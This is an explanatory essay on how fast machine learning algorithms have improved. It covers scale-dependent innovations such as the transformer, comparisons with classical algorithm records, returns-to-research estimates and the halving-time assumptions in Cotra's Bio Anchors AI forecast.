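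Gundlach and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with language models. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained by the same method with increasing amounts of compute. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so their growth rate relative to that baseline is zero. A forecast of another decade of exponential progress relative to LSTMs could therefore be correct even if developers who already use transformers see none of that progress.

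*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses this result to argue that the well-known eight-month halving time is mostly an artifact. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. Even if nothing else changed, a comparison with LSTMs would show an extra tenfold gain over those seven years, or 39% a year. The author guesses that changes to the learning algorithm other than the transformer have added less than a factor of 10 since 2018.

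One commenter on the post doubts that the original estimate makes this mistake. Ho and colleagues compared models of many sizes and dates, so the commenter argues that their method should have found no progress if newer transformers were no better than older ones with the same compute. This argument requires size and date to vary independently, but they rise together. A single scaling law fitted to LSTMs and transformers would tend to underestimate how much transformers gain from compute, and the difference could then show up as an effect of date. Some of the published rate probably comes from this, but how much is still unclear.

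### Which innovations need a large model?

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed that innovations differ in this way. They call an innovation compute-dependent if it helps little or does some harm at low compute but helps a lot at high compute, and compute-independent if it helps about equally at both. They used published results to classify seven innovations, and tested five of them on scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

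| Innovation | Classification | Estimate from published results | Measured gain, 50M | Measured gain, 110M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts (only a few specialized parts of the model handle each token) | Dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (parts of the attention mechanism share stored data) | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
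| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | Independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as predicted. But by these figures they only went from harmful to roughly neutral, so the experiment does not show the large benefit that is supposed to appear at scale.

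The compute-independent methods are more of a problem for the classification. Their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Sanderson and colleagues stopped every run after 50,000 steps, well before training would normally end, so part of the drop may reflect how far along each model was. If the gain did keep falling like this as models grew, the methods would soon provide no gain, and "compute-independent" would be the wrong name for them.

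Two of the published gains also seem to be wrong. Sanderson and colleagues define the gain as the baseline's steps divided by the steps the new method needs to reach the baseline's final loss, so a method that beats the baseline within the same number of steps must score at least 1. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, clearly better than the baseline's 3.542, so its reported gain of 0.96 can't be right. The same is true of the 0.93 reported for multi-query attention. Correcting these figures would strengthen the case that both methods improve with scale, but the errors make the other figures harder to trust.

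FlashAttention performs the same attention calculation with fewer slow transfers to and from memory, so its gain in FLOP should be exactly 1. The 1.06 in the smaller model is probably chance, which gives a rough idea of the noise in these measurements. It does save time, which a count of operations doesn't measure. Training the larger model took 320 minutes with FlashAttention, down from 484.

The estimates from published results are also rough. The upper figure of 11 for mixture of experts comes from comparing the GPU hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which differ in many other ways, and Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at no more than 2. Josephson (2025), who co-wrote the study, says in a summary titled *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent innovations account for "perhaps ~99%" of the gains. On the logarithmic scale that Gundlach and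 colleagues use, the estimates in the table give 86% to 89%. This is close to their 88%, but mostly by coincidence, because the two studies attribute the gains to different innovations.

### Can models this small support the result?

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. At the 40 training tokens per parameter that Gundlach and colleagues used, training it would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the curves to more than 50,000 times that compute. Even the 29-fold gap seems to need some extrapolation. The fitted curve implies that an LSTM would need nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach the loss at which that gap is measured, but the largest LSTM in the study used only about 10¹⁷.

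Over such a distance, a small change in slope has a huge effect. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction while holding the curves' values at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without adjusting the other constants, which also changed the predictions for the models they had trained, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent innovations accounted for most of the gain in every case. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that scale matters than they are for any particular total.

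For the same reason, coming within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate is weak confirmation. The 22,000 is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Parker Whitfill, which argues that such estimates are biased, notably because compute and measured efficiency are correlated. Whitfill argues that correcting for this might reduce the estimates about tenfold. That would lower the 22,000 to about 2,200, and Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360 would then be too large.

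The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate separately for each type of model and found that a second layer made the LSTM worse at every size they tried, but they can't rule out better settings, particularly for larger LSTMs. They also trained the LSTM to learn connections across at most 32 tokens, while the transformer could use 128. However, 128 tokens is very short for a transformer, and longer texts might have increased its advantage.

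Only a small share of these models' parameters does the actual language modeling. In the largest LSTM, about 19 million of the 20.5 million parameters are in a table that stores 384 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Kaplan's scaling rule was wrong partly because small models, where this table dominates, were a poor guide to large ones. Gundlach and colleagues avoid one of his mistakes by counting all the operations, and their transformer exponent agrees with a larger study that used the same tokenizer. The LSTM exponent has no comparable check. In earlier work on other tasks, one study of speech data found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs, but several others found that architecture hardly affects the slope.

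Data quality is the largest omission. Every model in the experiments learned from the same web text, so the results can't show whether better data changes the slope as well as the level. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that careful selection made a new dataset about ten times as efficient, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. An example in the comments on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that data can outweigh several years of published methods. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. The post's author suspects that Gopher's much larger collection of books explains the result, though better unpublished methods could also explain it.

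The same commenter lists more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that the ablations didn't cover, including an optimizer called Muon that he considers worth about 2x by itself. One of the paper's authors replied that the paper was meant to explain progress only up to the first half of 2023. That is a fair answer for the historical estimate, but it means the 12% share for "everything else" is little evidence about progress since then.

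### Did developers get the gains they were looking for?

The scaling experiments might reveal more about what developers wanted than about what algorithms can do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that progress so far has favored large scale. They illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula,

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until somebody buys more compute.

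But they also offer another explanation. Labs expected far more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that would work well with it, and little reason to perfect methods for small training runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers might find gains in small runs that nobody has looked for. Chess programmers likewise tuned their engines to the computers of the day, and much of the resulting progress disappears on older machines.

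There is some evidence of such gains. The combination of rotary encoding, layer normalization and FlashAttention did better in the smaller of Sanderson and colleagues' two models. Cunningham and colleagues also report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and they attribute the whole reduction to algorithms. The switch from LSTMs can't have contributed, because GPT-2 was already a transformer, and the other factors in the 2023 accounting multiply to less than 10. The 700-fold figure may include faster hardware, as the similar 600-fold fall in cost for nanochat does, but dividing it by six, the blog post's allowance for cheaper hardware, would still leave more than 100. Better data and methods from after 2023 would have to account for the rest, and those gains would have come while the target loss stayed fixed.

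None of this shows that small-scale research could replace a breakthrough like the transformer. Josephson thinks labs need a lot of compute to find the most valuable innovations, because these may look useless or harmful in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues raise the same possibility. Josephson reports that Tom Davidson, who helped develop the compute-equivalent gain, disagrees. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer labs can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that the "small" experiments at leading labs now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips, more than most independent researchers can get.

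The transformer itself is a better example for Davidson. In the scaling experiments, it was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at around 10¹⁵ FLOP, about a ten-millionth of a 2023 training budget. A researcher with very little compute could have seen that it was better, but not that its advantage would grow to hundreds of times. The Chinchilla correction supports Josephson, since it gave no visible gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

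## Does the classical record predict the machine learning rate?

Yearly rates from classical algorithms would have poorly predicted the rate in machine learning. The textbook record was consistent with almost any rate, and the solver record suggested a much lower rate than researchers have since measured. Accounting for how quickly research effort grew improves the forecasts somewhat, but the data for doing so are weak.

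### Where machine learning falls in the distribution

Most estimates of machine learning progress lie between 2x and 6x a year. A convenient middle value is 3x, or growth of 200% a year.

The median family in Sherry and Thompson's survey improved by only 28% a year, even on inputs of a billion items. Machine learning has improved far faster than that, but far more slowly than the 14% of families that improved by more than 1000% a year. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report on whether AI could speed up its own development, about a quarter of the families doubled their efficiency in less than a year on average. Excluding the fastest 14% leaves only about a dozen families that improved by 100% to 1000% a year. Every machine learning rate from 2x to 6x falls in that range.

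| Record used for the forecast | Growth per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Just under half of textbook families | about 0% | about 1 |
| Linear programming solvers, 2001–2020 | 12% | 3 |
| Median textbook family, n = 1 billion | 28% | 12 |
| Linear programming solvers, 1988–2004 | 66% | 160 |
| Machine learning at 3x a year | 200% | 59,000 |
| Fastest 14% of textbook families | over 1000% | over 26 billion |

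A forecaster in 2012 who knew only the textbook distribution would have predicted a ten-year gain anywhere from none to more than 26-billion-fold, even after excluding the slowest and fastest tenths of algorithm families. The actual gain was probably in that range, but the range is so wide that almost any outcome would be. The two solver rates give a much narrower range, but its upper end is too low by a factor of nearly 400.

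The survey's rules would also have excluded most innovations in language models, which look more like improvements in constant factors. Only 7% of textbook algorithm families improved in the 2010s, so a forecaster who treated image recognition as another such family would have expected no progress in that decade.

### Why have algorithms kept up with hardware?

There is still some reason to expect a connection. As Ho and colleagues (2024) note, studies of linear programming, satisfiability, game playing and deep learning have all found that better algorithms contributed about as much as better hardware.

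| Field | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms | Algorithm doublings per hardware doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming, about 20 years | 20 | 9 | 0.7 |
| Mixed-integer programming, about 20 years | 20 | 50 | 1.3 |
| Stockfish (chess), 2013–2021 | 8 | 32 | 1.7 |
| Language models, per year | 4 (all training compute) | 2.7 | 0.7 |

It is odd that computer chips and algorithms have improved at similar rates. A few huge companies develop chips, at great expense and with close coordination, while algorithms mostly come from small groups that watch and copy one another.

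The similarity probably arises partly because researchers chose to study fields where algorithms had done well. In the textbook survey, which has less of this bias, almost half of the algorithm families improved much more slowly than hardware. If the similarity in the other fields is real, at least three explanations are possible, and they predict different things for machine learning.

The first is theoretical insight, which doesn't require better hardware. Kadane's single-scan algorithm was as useful on a 1970s minicomputer as it is today. If machine learning advanced mainly through such insights, its progress would depend on how many people were working on the problem. Small models would benefit as much as large ones, and progress would continue if compute stopped growing. This explanation fits textbook algorithms, where discoveries became rarer after the 1970s even though hardware kept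 improving. But it doesn't explain why algorithms and hardware would improve at similar rates.

The second explanation is that some insights help only at scale. Researchers may know of a better method for years before computers are big enough for it. The number field sieve, for example, is faster than the alternatives only on large numbers. On this view, the rate at which machine learning becomes more efficient should depend on how fast compute grows, and the largest models should gain the most. If compute stopped growing, progress would slow once developers had used up the methods that suit their current scale. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction both fit this pattern.

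The third is that more hardware lets researchers try more ideas. A method that could only be found with more hardware might still run well on a small computer. Small models would then benefit too, but progress would slow if researchers stopped getting more compute for experiments.

The best evidence for the third explanation comes from chess. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compared Stockfish's progress since 2013 with the number of tests its developers and volunteers completed each day on Fishtest, the project's testing platform. Stockfish improved faster when more tests were completed, and a relationship this strong would appear only about 0.4% of the time if the tests made no difference. In the fitted formula, ten times as many tests make the program improve about 2.5 times as fast. Erdil and colleagues warn that causation could also run the other way,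 since people may test more when improvement looks easy.

Even if experiments are the main driver, progress might continue after hardware stops growing. Forethought notes that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same machines. They may also be able to learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But Forethought also considers the possibility that researchers have been making the easy improvements at each new scale, which they couldn't do if the scale stayed fixed.

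The history of processors provides a possible test of the two hardware explanations. Since the 2000s, single processors have improved more slowly, while computers have kept gaining processors. If hardware drives progress in algorithms, progress should have slowed for sequential algorithms but not for parallel ones. Tontici found that more problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones. This fits the prediction, but only weakly, because the pattern goes back to the 1980s, before the slowdown.

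The ratios in the table can also be used to forecast the machine learning rate. The three classical fields had between 0.7 and 1.7 algorithm doublings for each hardware doubling. Training compute for language models grew about fourfold a year, which is two doublings, so if the same ratios held, methods would have improved by a factor of 2.8 to 10 a year. That range is close to the measured rates of 2.7 and 6, and is a far better forecast than the raw solver rates give.

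This success depends on what counts as hardware, though. In the solver and chess comparisons, hardware meant the speed of one computer. The equivalent for machine learning is chip performance at a given price, which improves by only about 30% a year. With that figure, the same ratios predict that methods improve by only a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. Using total compute makes sense if researchers' access to compute is what matters, but a forecaster in 2012 would have had to know that.

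### Where the comparison breaks down

A faster sorting program is useful wherever people sort lists, because a correct one has to work on every list. Recognizing photographs has no equally exact definition of correctness. Researchers can reach a fixed ImageNet score with less compute by finding a better general learning method or tricks that help only with ImageNet. Such tricks raise the measured rate without reducing the compute that other tasks need, and they are hard to tell apart from general improvements.

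Developers of machine learning systems can also choose the training data, whereas a sorting program has to accept whatever list the user supplies. Better data may explain more of nanochat's advantage over GPT-2 than better learning algorithms do. The classical record contains nothing comparable to better data, so it could predict at most part of the total speed-up in machine learning.

Classical algorithms and machine learning also differ in whether useful lower bounds are known. For textbook problems that already have optimal algorithms, a forecaster can safely predict no further asymptotic speed-up. Machine learning has no useful lower bounds on training compute, so forecasters have to guess how much room for improvement is left. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after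 AI systems become able to do AI research themselves, a range whose ends differ by a factor of ten billion.

Researchers are also limited to fields with usable data. Erdil and colleagues quote the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who examined many technologies for a study of research productivity but could report on only a few. They wanted to include the falling price of light, for example, but couldn't work out which research to count, because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed.

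Research effort also grew at very different rates in the two fields. The figures in *Estimating Idea Production* imply that the number of people publishing on deep learning for computer vision grew by about 89% a year between 2012 and 2022. The number publishing on linear programming grew by about 8% a year. It would be surprising if the two fields had advanced at the same speed.

### Dividing progress by research effort

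A more careful forecast therefore transfers the amount of progress that each field got from its research, instead of its yearly rate. The usual starting point is a growth law that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for whole economies:

g = k × R^p × A^(−q).

Here A is efficiency, g is the growth rate of A, R is research input (such as the number of researchers), and k is a constant. The exponent p measures how much faster progress becomes with more research. If p is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. A smaller p could mean that researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent q measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises.

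Taking logarithms gives

ln g = ln k + p ln R − q ln A.

The growth rate of each side then has to match. Since A grows at the rate g,

growth rate of g = p × (growth rate of R) − q × g.

If efficiency grows at a steady rate, g doesn't change and the left side is zero. Therefore

g = (p/q) × (growth rate of R).

The ratio p/q is the returns to research. Forethought describes it as the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total past research. The two definitions agree when research grows at a constant rate, because total past research grows at that same rate.

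For example, suppose p is 1 and q is 0.5, so the returns are 2, and research input grows by 20% a year, compounding continuously. Efficiency then grows by 40% a year and doubles every 1.7 years. Each doubling makes further progress 1.41 times as hard, but research input also grows by a factor of 1.41 in those 1.7 years, so the growth rate stays the same. If research input stopped growing, the growth rate of efficiency would fall to 28% after the next doubling and 20% after the one after that.

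The law allows growth to be unsteady at first. If efficiency grows faster than the steady rate, difficulty rises faster than research can make up for, and growth slows toward that rate. The gap closes at roughly p times the growth rate of R. With p equal to 1, closing most of it takes more than a decade in a field whose research grows by 8% a year, but would take only one or two years if research grew as fast as it did in computer vision.

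### Estimates for five fields

Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns for five kinds of software. The simple ratio in the table is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input, both in logarithms. For every field except chess, research input is the number of authors with papers in OpenAlex, a publication database. The growth rates in that column follow from the published ratios.

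| Field | Efficiency growth per year | Research growth per year | Simple ratio | Estimated returns | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 152% | 89% | 1.45 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (less data needed) | 113% | 58% | 1.66 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Satisfiability solvers | 41% | 9% | 4.17 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 12% | 8% | 1.51 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Chess (Stockfish) | 55% | 23% (tests) | 2.4 | 0.8 | standard error 0.15 |

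Returns to research in classical fields predict the machine learning rate better than those fields' raw yearly rates do. If computer vision had the same returns as linear programming, its research growth would have made it 2.0 times as efficient each year. The returns from chess give a factor of 1.7, and those from satisfiability give 9.6. The measured factor was 2.5. The yearly rates of the three classical fields, between 1.12 and 1.55, are all below the measured factor.

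The uncertainty is still large. The 90% interval for linear programming alone implies a speed-up of anywhere from 1.2x to 7x a year for computer vision. The agreement would also change with other measures of research input, especially for the fields below.

- **Computer vision.** The researchers counted only papers on both computer vision and deep learning. That combination was new in 2012, so the number of authors started very low and grew quickly. Counting all computer vision researchers would probably give slower growth and higher returns.
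- **Linear programming.** The count includes everyone whose paper the database classifies under linear programming. Many of them probably use solvers and have never tried to make one faster.
- **Satisfiability.** Nobody measured the 41% growth in efficiency. Erdil and colleagues took the conclusion of Fichte and colleagues that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, and combined it with the usual assumption that hardware doubles in speed every two years. The high returns therefore follow partly from assuming that algorithms kept up with hardware.

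Chess is the only one of the five fields with detailed data, including 255 measurements of Stockfish's progress. The fitted returns are only about a third as high as the simple ratio, which shows how misleading that ratio can be. With a fitted p of 0.39 and research input growing by 23% a year, efficiency would take around a decade, about as long as the whole record, to approach its steady growth rate. If the fit is right, Stockfish's efficiency growth should eventually slow from 55% to about 19% a year unless testing expands faster.

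For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress each. They combined each rate with a broad initial guess, centered on returns of 1, and used Bayesian inference to find which values remained plausible. All four estimates are within 30% of the simple ratio. This method provides a range of uncertainty, but it can't make up for missing data or show that the growth law is correct.

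More data don't necessarily help if research and progress rise together. Erdil and colleagues also tested the law on the US economy, using yearly productivity figures from 1948 to 2014. Productivity and the number of researchers were correlated at 0.974, so the 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for estimating p and q separately. The results couldn't even rule out that the number of researchers had no effect. Machine learning has a similar problem, because researchers, compute and efficiency have all grown quickly together.

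### One number for algorithms in general

Forethought used these estimates and added one for algorithms in general by comparing the 28% median from Sherry and Thompson's survey with the growth of computer science in the United States. Programming jobs grew about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of degrees awarded each year grew 20- to 25-fold. Forethought puts the overall growth at about 7% a year, which gives returns of 28/7, or 4.

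Forethought says to treat this estimate with particular caution. One reason is that it depends on the choice of problem size. The 28% applies to problems with a billion items. With the survey's medians for a million and a thousand items, the same division gives returns of about 2.1 and 0.9, even though the productivity of the research hasn't changed.

Dividing every family's rate by the same 7% also can't narrow the survey's distribution. Nearly half of the families would have returns close to zero, and the fastest 14% would have returns of more than 30. A better comparison would count the people who worked on each problem. Most programmers have never tried to find a faster algorithm for nearest-neighbor search, and some families may not have improved because nobody was working on them.

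Forethought gave more weight to evidence from machine learning than from solvers and chess. It then raised its estimate by up to a factor of 2 for improvements made after training and for models that run faster, and perhaps by another factor of 2 for new capabilities that efficiency figures don't measure. Its best guess for AI software was returns of about 1 to 4, which it lowered to between 0.5 and 2 for a future in which hardware stops growing.

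The value 1 matters because Forethought was asking what would happen if AI systems did the research. More efficient software would let the same hardware run more of these AI researchers. With returns above 1, each doubling of efficiency would then take less time than the last, and with returns below 1, each would take more. The final range includes values above and below 1. Each of Forethought's adjustments is about as large as the difference between many of the fields, so the classical evidence had limited influence on the result.

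### Are the data good enough?

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) concludes that existing estimates rest on weak data and questionable models. Anson Ho was also one of the researchers behind the earlier *Estimating Idea Production*. The article appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter, whose posts represent only their authors' views (Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*).

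Ho and Whitfill repeated the earlier analysis with the number of papers as the research input, and added language models. Their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models, but with wide uncertainty. They then tried a measure based on staff and compute spending at OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT. The growth rates below are continuous, so 1.1 corresponds to a factor of 3 a year.

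| Quantity | Continuous growth rate | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Staff | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| Efficiency of language model training | 1.1 | 3.0 |

They estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes to compute, and weight the two inputs accordingly. Combined research input then grows at a rate of 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives returns of about 0.96. Changing the compute share within their range of 59% to 75% hardly affects this result. The rate of algorithmic progress matters much more, since rates of 2x and 6x a year would give returns of 0.6 and 1.6.

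Ho and Whitfill explain why none of the inputs behind the estimate of 0.96 is reliable, so its closeness to the estimates for chess and linear programming is only weak support for the classical comparison. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature of the transformer that came from computer vision. Including every paper on computer vision would add too much, because most have nothing to do with language models. Counting only OpenAI's resources leaves out academic research that OpenAI used. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise the estimated returns.

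The measure of progress has similar problems. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they assumed the rate was constant, but reasoning models may have sped up progress in recent years. Cunningham and colleagues list two of the biggest unknowns that AI companies could help resolve: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, and how they divide research spending between people, data and compute.

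Even a reliable value for the past might not apply if conditions changed. With returns of 0.96, the threefold yearly improvement in efficiency depends on research input also roughly tripling each year. If research input grew only 1.5x a year, efficiency growth would eventually slow to about the same rate. If the number of researchers grew while compute stayed fixed, Ho and Whitfill would divide the returns by three, which puts all of their estimates below 1.

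The growth law also sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, but experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work could hold back even millions of automated researchers. We can't learn how strong that limit is from studies of fields where research input grew by a few percent a year.

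Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of historical data. One option is to give groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group improves its algorithms, which would show how much progress depends on hardware. Another is to vary the training data and the algorithm separately, which would show how much of the measured progress comes from algorithms. Both would be expensive, and testing whether improvements work in the largest models would take as much compute as training one of those models.

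## How have AI forecasters used this record?

Without such experiments, forecasters have had to take a rate of algorithmic progress from whatever studies existed. The most influential AI forecast of the early 2020s assumed that better methods would halve the compute needed for advanced AI every two to three years. Most later measurements imply a rate several times as fast. The forecast also used evolution as an example of a process that required a very large amount of computation and produced intelligence.

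Ajeya Cotra wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. In it, she estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review, gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Six starting points and a discount

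Cotra began with the amount of compute that training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew this amount, so she worked it out from six biological quantities, or anchors. Three of them assume a neural network somewhat larger than the human brain. For these, training compute is

F × H × K × P^α,

where F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, H is how many seconds of experience it needs for one useful piece of feedback, and K × P^α is how many pieces of feedback a model with P parameters needs. H, the horizon length, was her biggest source of uncertainty. It might be a second for predicting the next word, or years for learning to run a research project.

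She then assumed that better methods would lower each requirement at a steady rate until the total reduction approached a cap. She set higher caps for anchors with larger requirements because she thought harder problems leave more room for improvement.

| Anchor | Compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight | Halving time | Cap on total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100 |
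| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100 |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000 |
| All animal brains in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000 |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the largest of these amounts would be too small. Finally, she compared the falling requirements with a forecast of how much compute a project could buy.

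### Where two to three years came from

Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, quotes Cotra's section on algorithmic progress, where she writes that she had done very little research on the subject and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the forecast.

Ajeya Cotra's main source was Hernandez and Brown, who reported a halving time of 16 months for image classifiers and about 13 months for mixed-integer programming solvers between 1996 and 2017. She chose not to examine Grace's report in detail, because most of it predates the deep learning boom and its results are hard to convert into halving times. Instead, she relied on Paul Christiano's impression that progress in Grace's six fields was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

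Cotra then lengthened these times for two reasons. Researchers could work directly on reducing the compute needed for a benchmark such as ImageNet, but nobody had trained a transformative model, so the compute needed to train one could fall only as a side effect of progress on other tasks. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control, and halving the compute needed for one of these would not halve the total. She said there was "massive room for judgment" about the size of the adjustment and expected many readers to change it.

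Koch and colleagues measured halving times of 3.5 and 6.3 years for solvers. These more reliable data would have given Cotra more reason to choose a long halving time, which would have made the forecast worse, because later estimates for machine learning are much shorter.

### A factor of 5 or a factor of 500

If the compute needed for a given result halves every 2.5 years, the middle of Cotra's range, it falls by a factor of about 5 between 2020 and 2026. If it halves every 8 months, the usual figure for language models, it falls by a factor of about 500.

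| Halving time | Halvings in six years | Total saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years (middle of Cotra's range) | 2.4 | 5 |
| 16 months (image classifiers) | 4.5 | 23 |
| 13 months (solvers) | 5.5 | 46 |
| 8 months (language models) | 9 | 512 |

Cotra's adjustment therefore accounts for about a third of the missing halvings. The other two-thirds come from the gap between the ImageNet rate and the later rate for language models. Even the fastest classical figure she cited would have been too slow by a factor of 11.

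Astral Codex Ten attributes the slow ImageNet rate to the easy target, since matching AlexNet left less room for improvement than advancing the frontier. But Erdil and Besiroglu found a much shorter halving time for a similarly easy target, so the measurement method probably matters at least as much as the target.

The factors of 5 and 500 also describe different things. The 500 comes from extrapolating how quickly the compute needed to predict text fell up to 2023. Cotra's rate was for a task that nobody had completed, and her reasons for expecting slower progress on it could still be right. The measured rate also includes gains from better training data, while she described incremental progress as coming from "architectures and learning algorithms". But if some gains grow with scale, as those from the transformer seem to, a measured average could understate the reduction in compute for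 training runs as large as she had in mind.

The relevant rate also depends on whether the model is the first to reach a given level of performance. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 that used less training compute than any earlier model to reach a given capability. By this measure, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A forecaster can use this rate to estimate how soon others could cheaply copy an existing capability. Cotra wanted to know when the first transformative model would become affordable, and the compute needed for that may fall much more slowly.

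### Would a better halving time have fixed the forecast?

Cotra shortened her timeline within two years. By 2022 her median was 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development, with a median of 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against data from Epoch AI. In that data, training compute grew 3.6-fold a year and efficiency grew 3-fold, a 200% increase, where the forecasters had assumed about 30%. With Epoch's figures, Davidson's model gives 2030.

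Astral Codex Ten concludes that correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current views. But the caps in her model would have removed much of the correction's effect. The calculation below uses her most heavily weighted anchor, the medium-horizon network. It starts with 10²³ FLOP of available compute in 2020, roughly what it took to train GPT-3, and increases it 3.6-fold a year.

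| Assumption about better methods | Year in which compute suffices |
|---|---|
| Requirement halves every 2 years | 2036 |
| Requirement falls 3-fold a year, no cap | 2031 |
| Requirement falls 3-fold a year, total saving stops at 1,000 | 2035 |

At a threefold yearly gain, better methods reach the cap in a little over six years, and all further gains have to come from more compute. Cotra's curves level off gradually instead of stopping, and she expected slower growth in compute, so her model would give different dates. But the cap can still matter as much as the halving time. For the two anchors that required the least compute, the cap was only 100, which better methods would reach in four and a half years with a halving time of 8 months. No study had measured how much room for improvement was left, so the caps rested on even less evidence than the halving times.

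*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* makes a related objection, that Cotra used single values for key parameters, so the final distribution left out her uncertainty about them. The comment was right that the range should have been wider, but it also predicted that the corrected forecast would be later, because of slower progress in hardware. Marius Hobbhahn, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, also criticized the fixed halving times and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data.

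Some critics think the problem extends beyond one parameter. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that averaging several estimates helps only if the process that produced them is sound. One commenter there suspects that an institution can get a long, careful report to arrive at whatever date it finds unsurprising. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, recalls putting his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. If the same spreadsheet gives 2030 or 2052 depending on who fills it in, most of the forecast comes from the inputs. The structure still has some use, since it let Crox identify which input differed most from later data. However, these retrospectives can check the inputs but not the date, because nobody has yet built the system in question.

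### Evolution as a slow algorithm

The evolution anchor is Cotra's estimate of how much computation it took to get from the first neurons to the human brain. Neurons appeared around 600 million years ago, which is about 10¹⁶ seconds. At any time there were about 10²¹ nematodes (tiny worms), and she assumes that each one's nervous system performs the equivalent of 10,000 operations a second. That makes 10²⁵ operations a second, and 10⁴¹ over the whole period.

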